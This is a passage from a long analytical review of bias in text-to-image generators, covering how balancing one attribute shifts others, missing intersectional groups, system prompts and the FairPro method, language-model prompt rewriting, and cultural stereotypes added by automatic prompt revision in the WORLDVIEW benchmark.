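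Skin tone showed a similar pattern. In Imagen 4 Fast's pictures, the average similarity between faces was 0.405 for the darkest skin tones and 0.183 for the next-darkest band. The higher figure comes from only 40 faces, which were all that Imagen 4 Fast drew with such dark skin in about 15,000 pictures. Those faces may have come from a few similar prompts, and the face-recognition software may be worse at telling darker faces apart. Flux Schnell showed a smaller difference, from 0.342 for the darkest skin to 0.251 for the lightest.

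The study suggests that a generator could show more dark-skinned people and still give them much the same face. Its prompts didn't name a race, so it doesn't show how an attribute modifier affects image quality.

### Why other traits move

A generator learns which traits appear together in its training pictures. If most of the South Asian athletes in those pictures are men, a prompt for a South Asian athlete will also make a man more likely. When the prompts specify ethnicity but not gender, the overall share of women is an average:

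share of women = sum over ethnic groups of (share of prompts naming the group × share of women the model draws for that group)

Balancing ethnicity therefore changes the gender mix whenever this average differs from the share of women that the plain prompt gives. This could explain the gender result in *DebiasPI*. The default pictures showed almost only white men, so equal racial shares would bring in more women if DALL·E 3 drew women more often in the other groups. The language model in front of DALL·E 3 may also have treated the list of races as a request for variety in general. Bonna and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

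In *BiasConnect*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) measured how balancing one attribute affects others. They used ITI-GEN, which adds learned tokens to prompts, to balance eight attributes one at a time in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of 26 occupations. In 29.4% of cases, another attribute became more skewed.

Their tool, BiasConnect, estimates these side effects in advance. To test the effect of ethnicity on gender, it generates 48 pictures from a plain prompt and 48 for each ethnic group. A question-answering model labels the gender of each person. The software then pools the pictures for the ethnic groups in equal numbers and calculates a score called intersectional sensitivity:

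intersectional sensitivity = distance from the gender target before − distance after

The score is positive if balancing ethnicity also improved gender balance and negative if it made gender balance worse. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match another. With two genders one step apart, this distance is the difference between the actual and target shares of men.

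Suppose a plain prompt gives 60% men, which is 0.10 from an even split. If the prompts for four ethnic groups give 50%, 60%, 70% and 100% men, the pooled set has 70% men and is 0.20 from an even split. The score is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10.

The score for real pictures of athletes was −0.198 because the South Asian athletes were mostly men. Some side effects were useful. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew informally dressed librarians as happy and formally dressed ones as serious, so varying their clothes also varied their expressions. Asking for salespeople of different ethnicities varied their clothes more than asking for different clothes did.

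The estimates had an average correlation of 0.696 with the results when Shukla and colleagues balanced the pictures with ITI-GEN. The correlation ranged from 0.399 for pharmacists to 0.997 for nurses, so the estimates are a useful warning but can't replace checking the final pictures. They are also sensitive to labelling errors, since changing 5% of the labels at random shifted them by 10%.

Attribute words can also change the objects in a picture. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked five generators for products such as a "laptop for women", with no people in the picture. All 20 of Flux.2 Pro's laptops for women were rose gold. When the prompt was "cup for women", Imagen 4 and Flux.2 Pro produced menstrual cups. In 26.6% of the cases that Choi and colleagues checked, all 20 pictures shared the same value for a feature such as colour. That figure probably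 overstates the stereotyping, because it includes ordinary features such as a background without text.

Adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced the differences between groups by 30.9% across three of the generators. Variety within each group fell for GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image and rose for Flux.2 Pro, though these changes weren't statistically significant overall. Still, Choi and colleagues show that cars for men and cars for women can become more similar because both converge on one standard car.

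### Several people in one picture

In a scene with several people, a modifier may affect the wrong person, because cross-attention doesn't confine each word's effect to the person it describes. In an example from OpenAI, the violinist tended to look Asian when the guitarist beside her was Asian. *BiasIG* found that all eight models it tested had trouble with prompts about relationships, including those for interracial couples.

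*DreamRenderer* (2025) offers one remedy. In the layers that matter most, it limits each subject's part of the image to its own description and image data. The other layers let the parts influence one another so that the scene still fits together.

A prompt for "a group of nurses" raises a different problem, because one correction applied to the whole scene pushes everyone toward the same demographic group. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, found that such corrections could improve the overall mix across many pictures while making the people within each picture less varied. Their method finds each person in the partly formed picture, assigns that person a random combination of gender and race, and steers only the part of the image where that person appears. They report much more variety within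 each picture, with little loss of quality, on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

Tests with one person per picture can miss stereotypes that appear when a picture shows two people. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön cite a study by Wan and Chang in which over 74% of DALL·E 3's pictures of two contrasting people showed gender stereotypes about jobs. The same model could draw people who didn't fit the stereotype when they appeared alone.

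### Balanced totals with a group missing

Even perfect totals for gender and ethnicity can hide a missing group. Here is an invented set of 100 pictures of "a doctor".

| | White | Black | Asian | Latino | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 15 | 0 | 20 | 15 | 50 |
| Men | 10 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

Half the doctors are women and a quarter are Black, but none is a Black woman. The deviation score is zero when gender and ethnicity are scored separately, but 0.045 when the same pictures are scored on the eight combinations of gender and ethnicity, with a target of 12.5% each. That is about five times the average score that chance alone would produce.

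Sometimes, though, separate totals for gender, race and age are enough to show that one combination is in the majority. In *BiasIG*, SDXL's pictures of "an attractive person" were 69.4% female, 94.7% white and 100% young. Since only 5.3% of the people weren't white, at least 64.1% must have been young white women.

### Choosing the attributes together

Sampling attributes jointly means choosing a combination of attributes for each picture. For the invented doctors, the software would write eight prompts, including "a Black woman who is a doctor", and use each for 12 or 13 pictures. DebiasPI could do the same by keeping one counter for each combination. If the generator follows the prompts, every listed combination will appear, and the choice of ethnicity can no longer shift the gender mix.

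Drawing gender and ethnicity at random for each picture, as FairT2I does, also makes every combination possible, but small batches will still miss some. With eight equally likely combinations, a batch of nine pictures has a 30% chance of showing no Black women.

*Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) introduces InterMit, a related method from the team that built BiasConnect. The user chooses several attributes and sets a target and a level of importance for each. InterMit first balances the attribute expected to help the whole set most, then adds others if needed, using prompts for every combination of the attributes it has balanced. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, InterMit left an average skew of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN, where 0 means no skew. Its pictures also had a higher computed quality score, 0.82 compared with 0.73.

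The comparison partly favours InterMit, because some tests involved more than the three attributes that ITI-GEN can normally handle. The skew score also averages the results for separate attributes, so it would not reflect the absence of Black women in the invented table. *KG-FairDiff* (2026), whose method accepts a rewritten prompt only if it reduces skew and keeps the user's meaning, reports smaller disparities for combinations of attributes as well as single ones.

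Joint sampling controls only the attributes on the list. The Black women could all be young and slim, for example, if the prompts leave age and body type open. Adding more attributes quickly becomes impractical, because two genders, four ethnic groups, three age bands and six skin types make 144 combinations. Some combinations may also be harder to generate than others. If the generator gives dark-skinned people similar faces, requesting more dark-skinned people won't make their faces more varied.

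Targets based on real populations need data for each combination of attributes. If 40% of doctors are women and 5% are Black, multiplying the two gives an estimate of 2% for Black women, which is right only if women make up the same share of Black doctors as of all doctors.

Checking the quality of every combination also takes many pictures. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compared three medical image generators across combinations of sex, race and age. Its method performed best in all 16 chest X-ray combinations with at least 20 images, but the smaller combinations had too few images to tell the generators apart.

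## System prompts in generators built on a language model

Many newer generators encode prompts with a full language model instead of CLIP, and their software adds a system prompt before the user's prompt. Park and colleagues found that these generators were more skewed than others and blamed the system prompts. Their results show that changing the system prompt can reduce the skew somewhat, but give only weak evidence that the default prompts caused it.

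### From system prompt to picture

*i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how design choices affect image generators, describes how developers moved from CLIP text encoders to T5, an older kind of language model, and most recently to the kind that powers chatbots.

Alibaba's Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the software places every request in a template. The template begins with a system prompt, which is an instruction to describe the colour, quantity, shape, size, texture and position of the objects and background in the image. Next come the user's words and a few markers that end the user's turn and open the model's.

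A chatbot would now write a reply. Qwen-Image instead passes the numbers that the language model has computed for the text to the network that draws the picture. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software first discards the numbers for the system prompt and keeps those for the user's words and five closing markers.

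The system prompt still has an effect, because the language model computes the numbers for each word partly from the words before it.

The closing markers could also carry some of this effect. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen-Image short prompts, the markers received 76% of the attention that the drawing network gave to the text. But replacing the markers' numbers with an average from 100 other prompts usually left the picture almost unchanged, so the system prompt probably acts mainly through the user's words. The test isn't conclusive, because all those prompts came with the same system prompt.

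SANA, a fast open generator, works in a similar way. As *SANA* explains, its developers replaced T5 with a small language model, Google's Gemma 2, and added a long instruction to make pictures match their prompts better. The instruction is to write an "enhanced prompt" with more visual detail, and it includes examples such as turning "a cat sleeping" into a fluffy white cat on a sunny windowsill. SANA uses only the numbers that Gemma 2 computes for the text and never writes the enhanced prompt.

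Neither system prompt tells the model which gender or ethnicity to give people. The design remains in use, and the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor that encodes prompts with the newer Qwen3-VL.

### The COMPBIAS benchmark

Park and colleagues wrote 1,024 prompts to compare generators, with 256 at each of four levels of detail. They call the set COMPBIAS, or SysBiasBench on their project page.

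| Level | What the prompt contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | A job | "an accountant" |
| Simple | A job and one attribute | "male accountant" |
| Context | A job, one attribute and an activity | "a male accountant is preparing financial reports" |
| Rewritten | A long description that a language model wrote from the job alone | An accountant at a cluttered desk, with ledgers, a calculator and a city view |

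Each generator made 10,240 pictures, ten per prompt. A question-answering model, Llama 3.2, labelled the main person's gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The first comparison covered six generators, and the team later added FLUX.2 and OmniGen2, which also use system prompts.

For each prompt and attribute, they calculated a normalised discrepancy score:

discrepancy = √(sum of (p_i − 1/N)²) ÷ √(1 − 1/N)

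Here p_i is the share of pictures that show group i, and N is the number of groups. The result is 0 for equal shares and 1 if every picture shows the same group. With two genders, eight men and two women score 0.6. The score is the earlier deviation score divided by its maximum and then square-rooted. With only ten pictures, even a generator that gave men and women equal odds would average about 0.25.

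The table gives results for the first six generators, using labels from InternVL3, a second question-answering model. The last column gives the CLIP similarity between pictures made from the same prompt, where 1 would mean identical.

| Generator | Encodes prompts with a chatbot-style language model | Average discrepancy | Similarity of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | No | 0.823 | 0.848 |
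| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | No | 0.806 | 0.860 |
| FLUX.1-dev | No | 0.825 | 0.869 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | No | 0.842 | 0.840 |
| SANA1.5 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.874 |
| Qwen-Image | Yes | 0.867 | 0.911 |

SANA and Qwen-Image were the most skewed, and they also had the highest alignment scores at every level of detail. But the differences in skew were modest. SANA's skew score was only 0.02 higher than FLUX.1 Kontext's, and all six generators were far from an even mix.

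The comparison can't show that the language model is responsible, because the six generators also differ in size, training images and training methods. Qwen-Image's images were more alike in general, and a generator that produces nearly the same image every time will also produce nearly the same person.

A better test would change only the encoder and keep the drawing network and training pictures the same. Zeng and colleagues did this, but they measured how well the pictures matched the prompts, not who appeared in them.

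Park and colleagues also concluded that better alignment brings greater skew. The two scores had a correlation of 0.948 across their levels of detail. But there are only four levels, and longer prompts tend to raise alignment scores anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that a generator must become more skewed to follow prompts better.

### Why naming one attribute can narrow the others

Naming an attribute in the prompt, as in "male accountant" instead of "an accountant", raised the average discrepancy from 0.859 to 0.900 on Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.909 on SANA. These scores exclude the named attribute, so the increase comes entirely from the other attributes. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced images of white, blonde women.

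Park and colleagues attribute the increase to stereotypes the models have already learned, which a demographic word strengthens. The increase could also occur without any change in the generator's associations. Suppose a generator draws five Asian men and five white women for "a civil engineer". The images are evenly split between the two ethnic groups, but adding "female" leaves only white women. Gender and ethnicity were already linked in the images from the plain prompt, but the overall ethnic mix didn't show it.

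This can't explain much for jobs that a generator almost always draws as men, because the plain prompt yields few women. For those jobs, pictures matching the prompt with "female" added may have been rare in the training data, and the few examples may have looked alike. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes.

### Does the default system prompt cause the skew?

Park and colleagues looked for the influence of the system prompt at several points between the user's words and the picture.

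| What they examined | Did they change the system prompt? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in SANA's pictures and in text written by its language model | No | They agreed for 64% of occupation prompts |
| The language model's choice between sentences about a man and a woman | Yes, they removed it | 27% of male-leaning jobs and 36% of female-leaning jobs became neutral |
| Gender associations in the encoded prompt | Yes, they removed it | The associations became weaker |
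| The finished pictures | Yes, they removed it | Average discrepancy fell from 0.876 to 0.867 on SANA and from 0.902 to 0.890 on Qwen-Image |

For the first test, the researchers had Gemma 2 write out the reply that SANA never produces in normal use. With the system prompt in place, all ten replies to "a farmer" contained words for men, and all ten pictures showed men. They repeated this for other prompts and checked whether the text and the pictures leaned towards the same gender. They could not do the same for Qwen-Image because its language model tended to answer that it saw a blank image.

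This evidence is only a correlation. SANA doesn't use the written replies to make pictures, and the replies and pictures may both reflect the same association between farming and men in the training data. Chance could also account for most of the 64% agreement. If three-quarters of the texts and three-quarters of the pictures leaned towards men, and the rest towards women, they would agree 62.5% of the time even if they were unrelated. Agreement fell to 55% for prompts with one attribute and 53% for those that also described an activity.

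In the other tests, the researchers removed the system prompt and observed what changed. Two of these tests show that the system prompt strengthens gender associations inside the language model. But weakening these associations by removing the prompt barely affected the pictures. The average discrepancy fell by about 0.01 on each generator, and on SANA the score for gender rose from 0.906 to 0.916.

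Removing the default system prompt may understate its effect. The image-generating networks were probably trained on prompts encoded with it, so removing it gives them embeddings that differ from those used in training. Training two copies of a generator with different system prompts would be a fairer test.

On the present evidence, the default system prompts account for little of the skew. The paper's abstract calls them "a primary driver", a claim the pictures don't support. The project page describes them more cautiously as "an important pathway".

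### How FairPro rewrites the system prompt

Even if the default instruction isn't the main cause, a different one might help. FairPro, the method that Park and colleagues propose, writes a new system prompt for each request:

1. The software sends the user's prompt to the generator's own language model, with an instruction to look for stereotypes that the default system prompt might bring out.
2. The language model reasons about them and writes a new system prompt.
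3. The software puts the new system prompt in place of the default and leaves the user's words unchanged.
4. The language model encodes both texts, and the generator draws the picture as usual.

Given the prompt "an accountant", Qwen-Image's language model listed a middle-aged man as the stereotype. Its new system prompt was an instruction to describe a person working in accounting and to vary the person's gender, age, ethnic background, body type and abilities. The method needs one extra call to the language model and no retraining.

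The user's words still reach the encoder, so "female" in the prompt "a female data engineer" keeps its effect. In the sample pictures for that prompt, the engineers were all women but varied in ethnicity.

The table shows the discrepancy scores across all four levels of the benchmark. Lower is more even.

| Attribute | SANA1.5, default | SANA1.5, no system prompt | SANA1.5, FairPro | Qwen-Image, default | Qwen-Image, no system prompt | Qwen-Image, FairPro |
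|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.771 | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.816 |
| Age | 0.946 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 0.978 | 0.966 | 0.958 |
| Ethnicity | 0.828 | 0.799 | 0.709 | 0.826 | 0.809 | 0.741 |
| Appearance | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.745 | 0.878 | 0.866 | 0.859 |
| Average | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.844 |

FairPro lowered every score, so changing the system prompt changes who appears, but most of the skew remains. With two genders, the scores imply that the less common gender for a prompt rose on average from about 4% to 9% of the pictures on Qwen-Image, and from about 5% to 11% on SANA. The age skew hardly changed on either generator.

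On a separate set of 100 prompts from an earlier study, the average fell from 0.823 to 0.777 on SANA and from 0.847 to 0.821 on Qwen-Image. FairPro also has no setting for how many pictures should show each group, so users can't choose a target mix, such as workforce figures, as they can with target-based prompting.

SANA's pictures matched their prompts slightly less well with FairPro. For occupation prompts, the alignment score fell from 0.275 to 0.262. Removing the system prompt gave 0.269, so some of the loss probably comes from giving up SANA's detailed default instruction. Some of it may not be a real loss, because CLIP can give a lower score to a picture that goes against a stereotype. Qwen-Image's alignment stayed the same at three of the four levels and fell slightly at the other.

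### A fixed request for fairness made the skew worse

Park and colleagues then removed parts of FairPro to find out which ones mattered, using only the occupation prompts.

| System prompt | Discrepancy on SANA1.5 | Discrepancy on Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.857 | 0.859 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| Fixed request for a fair instruction | 0.872 | 0.880 |
| FairPro without the user's prompt | 0.842 | 0.849 |
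| FairPro without step-by-step reasoning | 0.816 | 0.823 |
| FairPro in two calls | 0.791 | 0.801 |
| FairPro | 0.746 | 0.804 |

In the "fixed" version, the language model wrote a fair system prompt without seeing the user's prompt or first considering possible stereotypes. The paper describes the result as a minimal reduction in bias, but its table shows bias increasing on both generators. A general appeal to fairness may shift every picture in the same direction, as the ENTIGEN sentence did for skin colour.

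Including the user's prompt made the biggest difference. Without it, FairPro did little better than the default system prompt, even when the language model reasoned about stereotypes. That makes sense, since a correction should add more men to images of dental assistants but more women to images of accountants. Splitting the reasoning and the writing into two calls gave no clear benefit.

### Peinl's experiment with user prompts

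Peinl had language models rewrite the user's prompt and did not change the generators' own text processing. He collected 41 prompts, many of them from earlier studies. ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral each rewrote them for three generators: Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and a version of Stable Diffusion XL. Each generator made four pictures for every original and rewritten prompt, 2,460 in total.

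Peinl told the language model to act as an ethics board member supervising an image generator, analyze possible biases, and then write a prompt that avoided them. Peinl also explained that the generator makes its four pictures independently and "cannot add diversity on its own", so the language model would probably have to write four separate prompts.

The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 14 job prompts. The last column counts the jobs for which none of the four pictures went against the job's gender stereotype.

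| Prompt writer | Men (%) | Non-white people (%) | Jobs with the less common gender missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 61.0 | 25.4 | 12 |
| ChatGPT | 53.4 | 56.9 | 1 |
| Claude | 55.9 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Llama | 54.1 | 47.5 | 7 |
| Mistral | 50.9 | 56.1 | 2 |

The last column is more informative than the overall share of men, which hides most of the original problem because all-male firefighters and all-female flight attendants partly cancel out. Each row covers only 57 to 68 people, so small differences between the language models mean little, but the improvement over the original prompts is too large to dismiss.

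The language models also determined the target distribution, since no one had set one. Their prompts usually specified two women among four doctors but at most one among four soldiers. Peinl considered this sensible, though he noted that even one woman in four would be too many for firefighters in Germany, where women are under 3% of professionals and 11% of volunteers.

The language models' rewritten prompts sometimes did not address a skew. The generators drew mostly women for "an emotional person", but the rewritten prompts varied the emotion, age and ethnicity more than the gender. A generator could also fail to draw what the new prompt described. When Claude and Llama added a prosthetic leg to the description of a ballet dancer, the version of Stable Diffusion XL drew two healthy legs, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the prosthetic leg but left out the other leg.

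Most of the historical prompts gave correct results. The exceptions included Mistral, which made three of four kings of England female, and ChatGPT, which specified a female pope. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated a Black pope instead.

Detailed prompts caused more problems. One language model removed the gun from a prompt for a soldier with a gun, and Claude gave a Russian model black skin. Peinl suggests adding an instruction to leave detailed prompts unchanged.

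Rewriting also takes time. On the university's own hardware, Llama took about 20 seconds to write the prompts, compared with 14 seconds to generate the images.

### Why the two studies disagree

Park and colleagues also tried rewriting the user's prompt, using the same language models as in FairPro and keeping the default system prompt. The discrepancy score rose from 0.857 to 0.862 on SANA and fell from 0.859 to 0.850 on Qwen-Image. They concluded that rewriting has no clear benefit for skew, although it improved alignment.

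The conflict most likely comes from the wording of the new prompts. In Park and colleagues' example, "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which varies the place but leaves the doctor's gender and ethnicity to the generator. In Peinl's experiment, ChatGPT and Claude more often described specific, visible people.

That difference may come partly from the size of the language models. SANA's has about 2 billion parameters and Qwen-Image's 7 billion, while the version of Llama that Peinl ran has 70 billion. When he tried the much smaller Phi-4, it kept writing "diverse representation" instead of describing particular people. Llama's size wasn't enough to remove the skew, though, since one gender was still missing for seven of the 14 jobs.

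The number of prompts per job also affects the skew. At the "rewritten" level of COMPBIAS, a language model wrote one expanded prompt for each job, which was used for all ten pictures. It described a credit analyst as a young woman in her late twenties and an agricultural scientist as a middle-aged man with a beard. A generator that follows such a prompt will draw ten women or ten men and score close to 1 for gender, even if the language model chose women and men equally often across all the jobs. With four separate prompts for a job, two can describe women and two can describe men.

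This also limits how far Park and colleagues' results at that level can support their claim that rewriting increases skew. Compared with the plain occupation prompts, the average score rose from 0.859 to 0.940 on Qwen-Image but fell slightly on SANA, from 0.857 to 0.848. InternVL3's labels, however, showed an increase on SANA.

The choice of metric probably doesn't explain the conflict. Peinl's pooled shares and his count of jobs with a missing gender both improved sharply, and the discrepancy score would also have fallen if two of four doctors were women.

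The generators might explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. The three that Peinl used have no system prompt, whereas SANA and Qwen-Image kept theirs during the rewriting test. Removing the system prompts changed the pictures little, however, so they are unlikely to have cancelled a strong effect from rewriting. It may matter more that Qwen-Image sometimes fails to follow modifiers. Dai and colleagues found that it drew men for "a woman mover". Giving Peinl's instruction to ChatGPT and sending the four resulting prompts to Qwen-Image would distinguish between these explanations, but neither study did this.

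Providers can have reasons unrelated to fairness for rewriting prompts. OpenAI, for example, had ChatGPT add detail to prompts for DALL·E 3. Zeng and colleagues found that training on long captions improves generators overall but makes them worse at short prompts, and that rewriting the prompt reduces this weakness. A language model instructed only to add detail may specify a person's gender as well as details such as furniture and lighting.

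*KG-FairDiff* uses a language model to rewrite prompts, drawing on about 1,200 stored facts about cultures and bias. It rejects rewrites that don't reduce skew, so it should reject a prompt that makes every credit analyst a young woman.

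## Cultural stereotypes added by automatic prompt revision

When a language model expands "a doctor" into a full scene, it also has to invent details of the setting, such as the street and the food. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (September 2026), Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues examined what three commercial systems add when the prompt names a place. They found that the rewriting often inserts clichés, such as pyramids for Egypt and chalets for Switzerland. Providers introduced this rewriting partly to make images more varied. Microsoft's guide to DALL·E 3's rewriting, *Prompt transformation*, gives the aim as "more diverse and higher-quality images".

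### The WORLDVIEW benchmark

The benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts from 280 short English prompts, 20 in each of 14 areas of life such as housing, work, religion and policing. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote them together to avoid building in American or Western European assumptions. Each prompt also has 31 versions that name a place and use a language spoken there, so "a living room" becomes "a living room in Italy", written in Italian. Including the plain English prompts, the benchmark has 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. Some places appear in more than one language, such as Switzerland, which appears in German, French and Italian.

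Urman and colleagues sent the prompts to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. They analysed one revised prompt and one picture for each accepted request. DALL·E 3's political results are incomplete because it refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China, compared with under 17% for English-speaking places.

Automatic prompt revision can add ethnicities and national symbols that the original prompt did not mention. DALL·E 3 expanded "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. It rewrote "a person doing sports in Egypt" as a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background. It added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to a prompt for an opposition politician in Australia.

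### How far a named place moves the prompt

The first score, contextual markedness, compares two revised prompts, one from the plain request and one from the same request with a place. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is

markedness = 1 − cos(A, B)

where A is the list for the plain version, B is the list for the version with a place, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and rises as the meanings diverge. Each place's score is the average over its prompts.

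The United States had the lowest markedness on all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland had the highest, reaching 0.47 on DALL·E 3 for prompts in Finnish, and Middle Eastern and North African places were nearly as high. So when a user names no place, the rewritten prompt is most similar to one for the United States, which is the unmarked default for settings, just as there is an unmarked default for people.

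A high score can be appropriate, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Ohio. Every score also partly reflects chance because, as Microsoft notes, rewriting the same prompt twice can give different results. Urman and colleagues don't report the distance between two rewrites of the same plain prompt, so it is unclear how much of the American score of 0.21 is related to America. The comparison also favours English-speaking places, because the plain prompts are in English and most of the other prompts change both the place and the language. The ranking is more informative than the size of any single score, although it was only moderately consistent across the three systems.

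### How few words, and how widely spread

Markedness can't distinguish a detailed account of Swiss life from a chalet in every picture. The second score, cultural flattening, looks for the chalet. Urman and colleagues list the words that the rewriting inserted for each place, leaving out place names and common filler. They then give each word a higher weight if it is frequent for that place and rare for the others. A word counts as distinctive if its weight is in the top quarter for that system. The score combines two shares:

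prevalence = distinctive words ÷ all different words inserted for the place

spread = prompts with at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words ÷ all prompts

flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

Suppose 18% of the different words inserted for a place are distinctive, and at least one of the top ten appears in 90% of its prompts. The flattening score is then (0.18 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.54.

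Those invented figures are close to the real ones for Switzerland, which scored above 0.48 on every system in all three languages. For the Swiss and Nordic places with the highest scores, only 15–22% of the inserted vocabulary was distinctive, but at least one of the top ten words appeared in 77–96% of prompts, including prompts unrelated to mountains or snow. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

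The table shows some of the ten most distinctive words for three places. The Swiss words come from the prompts in German.

| Place | DALL·E 3 | Imagen 4 | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | alps, chalet, snow, fondue, chocolate | alps, chalet, snow, edelweiss, dirndl | alps, chalet, snow, meadow, village |
| Egypt | pyramid, sphinx, desert, papyrus | pyramid, palm, sand, desert | pyramid, mosque, pharaonic, ancient |
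| United States | skyscraper, eagle, picket, baseball | cab, brownstone, frisbee, corn | suburban, porch, autumn, ethnicity |

Urman and colleagues judged from lists like these that the vocabulary for many places was stereotyped as well as narrow. This is an interpretation rather than a measurement, but the examples for Egypt are hard to dispute because they replace a modern country with an ancient one. Some additions are also inaccurate. Imagen 4's top ten words for Switzerland in both French and Italian include "lederhosen", a costume associated mainly with Bavaria and Austria. The American words are clichés too, so even the lowest markedness doesn't rule out stereotypes.

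The flattening score is an average of two shares, so it can be high when only one of them is, even though Urman and colleagues write that a place is flattened only if both are high. Switzerland scores near the top because of spread alone. Spread is also easy to trigger, because a prompt that mentions only a lake counts as much as one that mentions a chalet, fondue and edelweiss.

### Do the words reach the pictures?

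Places whose revised prompts differed more from the plain version also tended to have pictures that differed more. The correlation across prompts was 0.27 for DALL·E 3, 0.28 for GPT Image 1.5 and 0.50 for Imagen 4. But an image model that learned from the same web pages might draw pyramids for Egypt even without the revised prompt.

Alsudais (2025) had the same difficulty in an earlier study, *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, which used DALL·E 3 to generate pictures of people of 206 nationalities cooking, jogging, drinking coffee, playing football and working at a laptop. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the revised prompts for pictures that showed traditional clothing, and in 16.6% of the rest. Some of that gap comes from the choice of activities. Prompt revision added "traditional" to 88% of the cooking prompts, where it can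 describe the food, and the cooking pictures also showed the most traditional clothing on average.

Alsudais also found traditional clothing in 25.7% of the pictures from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 31.1% for DALL·E 3. Gemini's API returned no revised prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the clothing came from prompt rewriting or from the image model.

Urman and colleagues separated the two with an experiment. They took the prompts for Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, all in English, along with GPT Image 1.5's revised versions. They gave both sets to SDXL Lightning, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, and to FLUX.2, neither of which has a revision layer. Everything else stayed the same, so any consistent difference between the two sets of pictures must come from the revised wording. (FLUX.2 does have a system prompt, and Park and colleagues found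 that system prompts can strengthen gender associations in other open models, but it was the same for both sets.)

A question-answering model then described every picture, and the team calculated both scores from these descriptions. Markedness rose significantly for all four places on FLUX.2 and for all except India on SDXL. The table gives the flattening scores.

| Place | SDXL, original prompts | SDXL, revised prompts | FLUX.2, original prompts | FLUX.2, revised prompts |
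|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.695 | 0.851 | 0.897 | 0.980 |
| India | 0.987 | 1.020 | 1.010 | 1.030 |
| United Kingdom | 0.715 | 0.956 | 0.850 | 1.290 |
| United States | 0.588 | 0.627 | 0.629 | 0.636 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Several of these scores are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. The appendix describes the score as "prevalence + spread", so the figures are probably sums rather than averages. Halving them gives a rise from about 0.37 to 0.43 on SDXL and from 0.42 to 0.49 on FLUX.2. The relative increase is about 16% on each model either way, but the published figures shouldn't be compared with the scores of about 0.5 for the revised prompts.

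The averages also depend heavily on the United Kingdom, which accounts for about half of the total rise in flattening on SDXL and four-fifths of it on FLUX.2. The United States hardly changed. With only four places, Urman and colleagues did not test whether the rise was statistically significant.

Changes in particular words are stronger evidence. For the United Kingdom, the share of FLUX.2's pictures whose descriptions mentioned the Union Jack rose from about 12% with the original prompts to 40% with the revised ones. On SDXL it rose from 2% to 18%. The share of FLUX.2's Australian pictures with deserts rose from zero to 14%. Both changes passed tests that compared pictures from the same original prompt, and they show that the revised wording can add stereotypes to a picture.

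### India and Switzerland

India was the exception. SDXL and FLUX.2 drew bindis, dhotis and curry even from the original prompts, and the revised prompts added other stereotypes, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Turning off revision would therefore remove only some of the stereotypes about India. Urman and colleagues suggest that India's flattening score barely rose because it was already close to the maximum, but if the scores are sums, the maximum is 2 and India's score was only half that.

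The experiment used only English prompts, although revision marked many of the tested places more heavily when prompts were in other languages. The team added a smaller check on Switzerland, with three versions of each of the 280 prompts: a translation into German, French or Italian, an English version ending "in Switzerland", and GPT Image 1.5's revision of that English version. Comparing the two English versions isolates the effect of revision. Revision still changed the pictures considerably and brought in words such as "fondue" and "lederhosen", whereas changing only the language brought in unrelated words such as "billboard". This supports the main result, though the team did not remove pictures in which the image model had misinterpreted the translated prompt.

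One system produced all the revised prompts in both experiments, using the language model GPT-5.4 nano. The team chose this model, one of twelve that OpenAI lists for the task, partly to save money. A larger model might rely less on clichés. OpenAI has since released newer image models, including GPT-Image-2.6, so the results may not describe its current products.

### What this means for remedies that rewrite prompts

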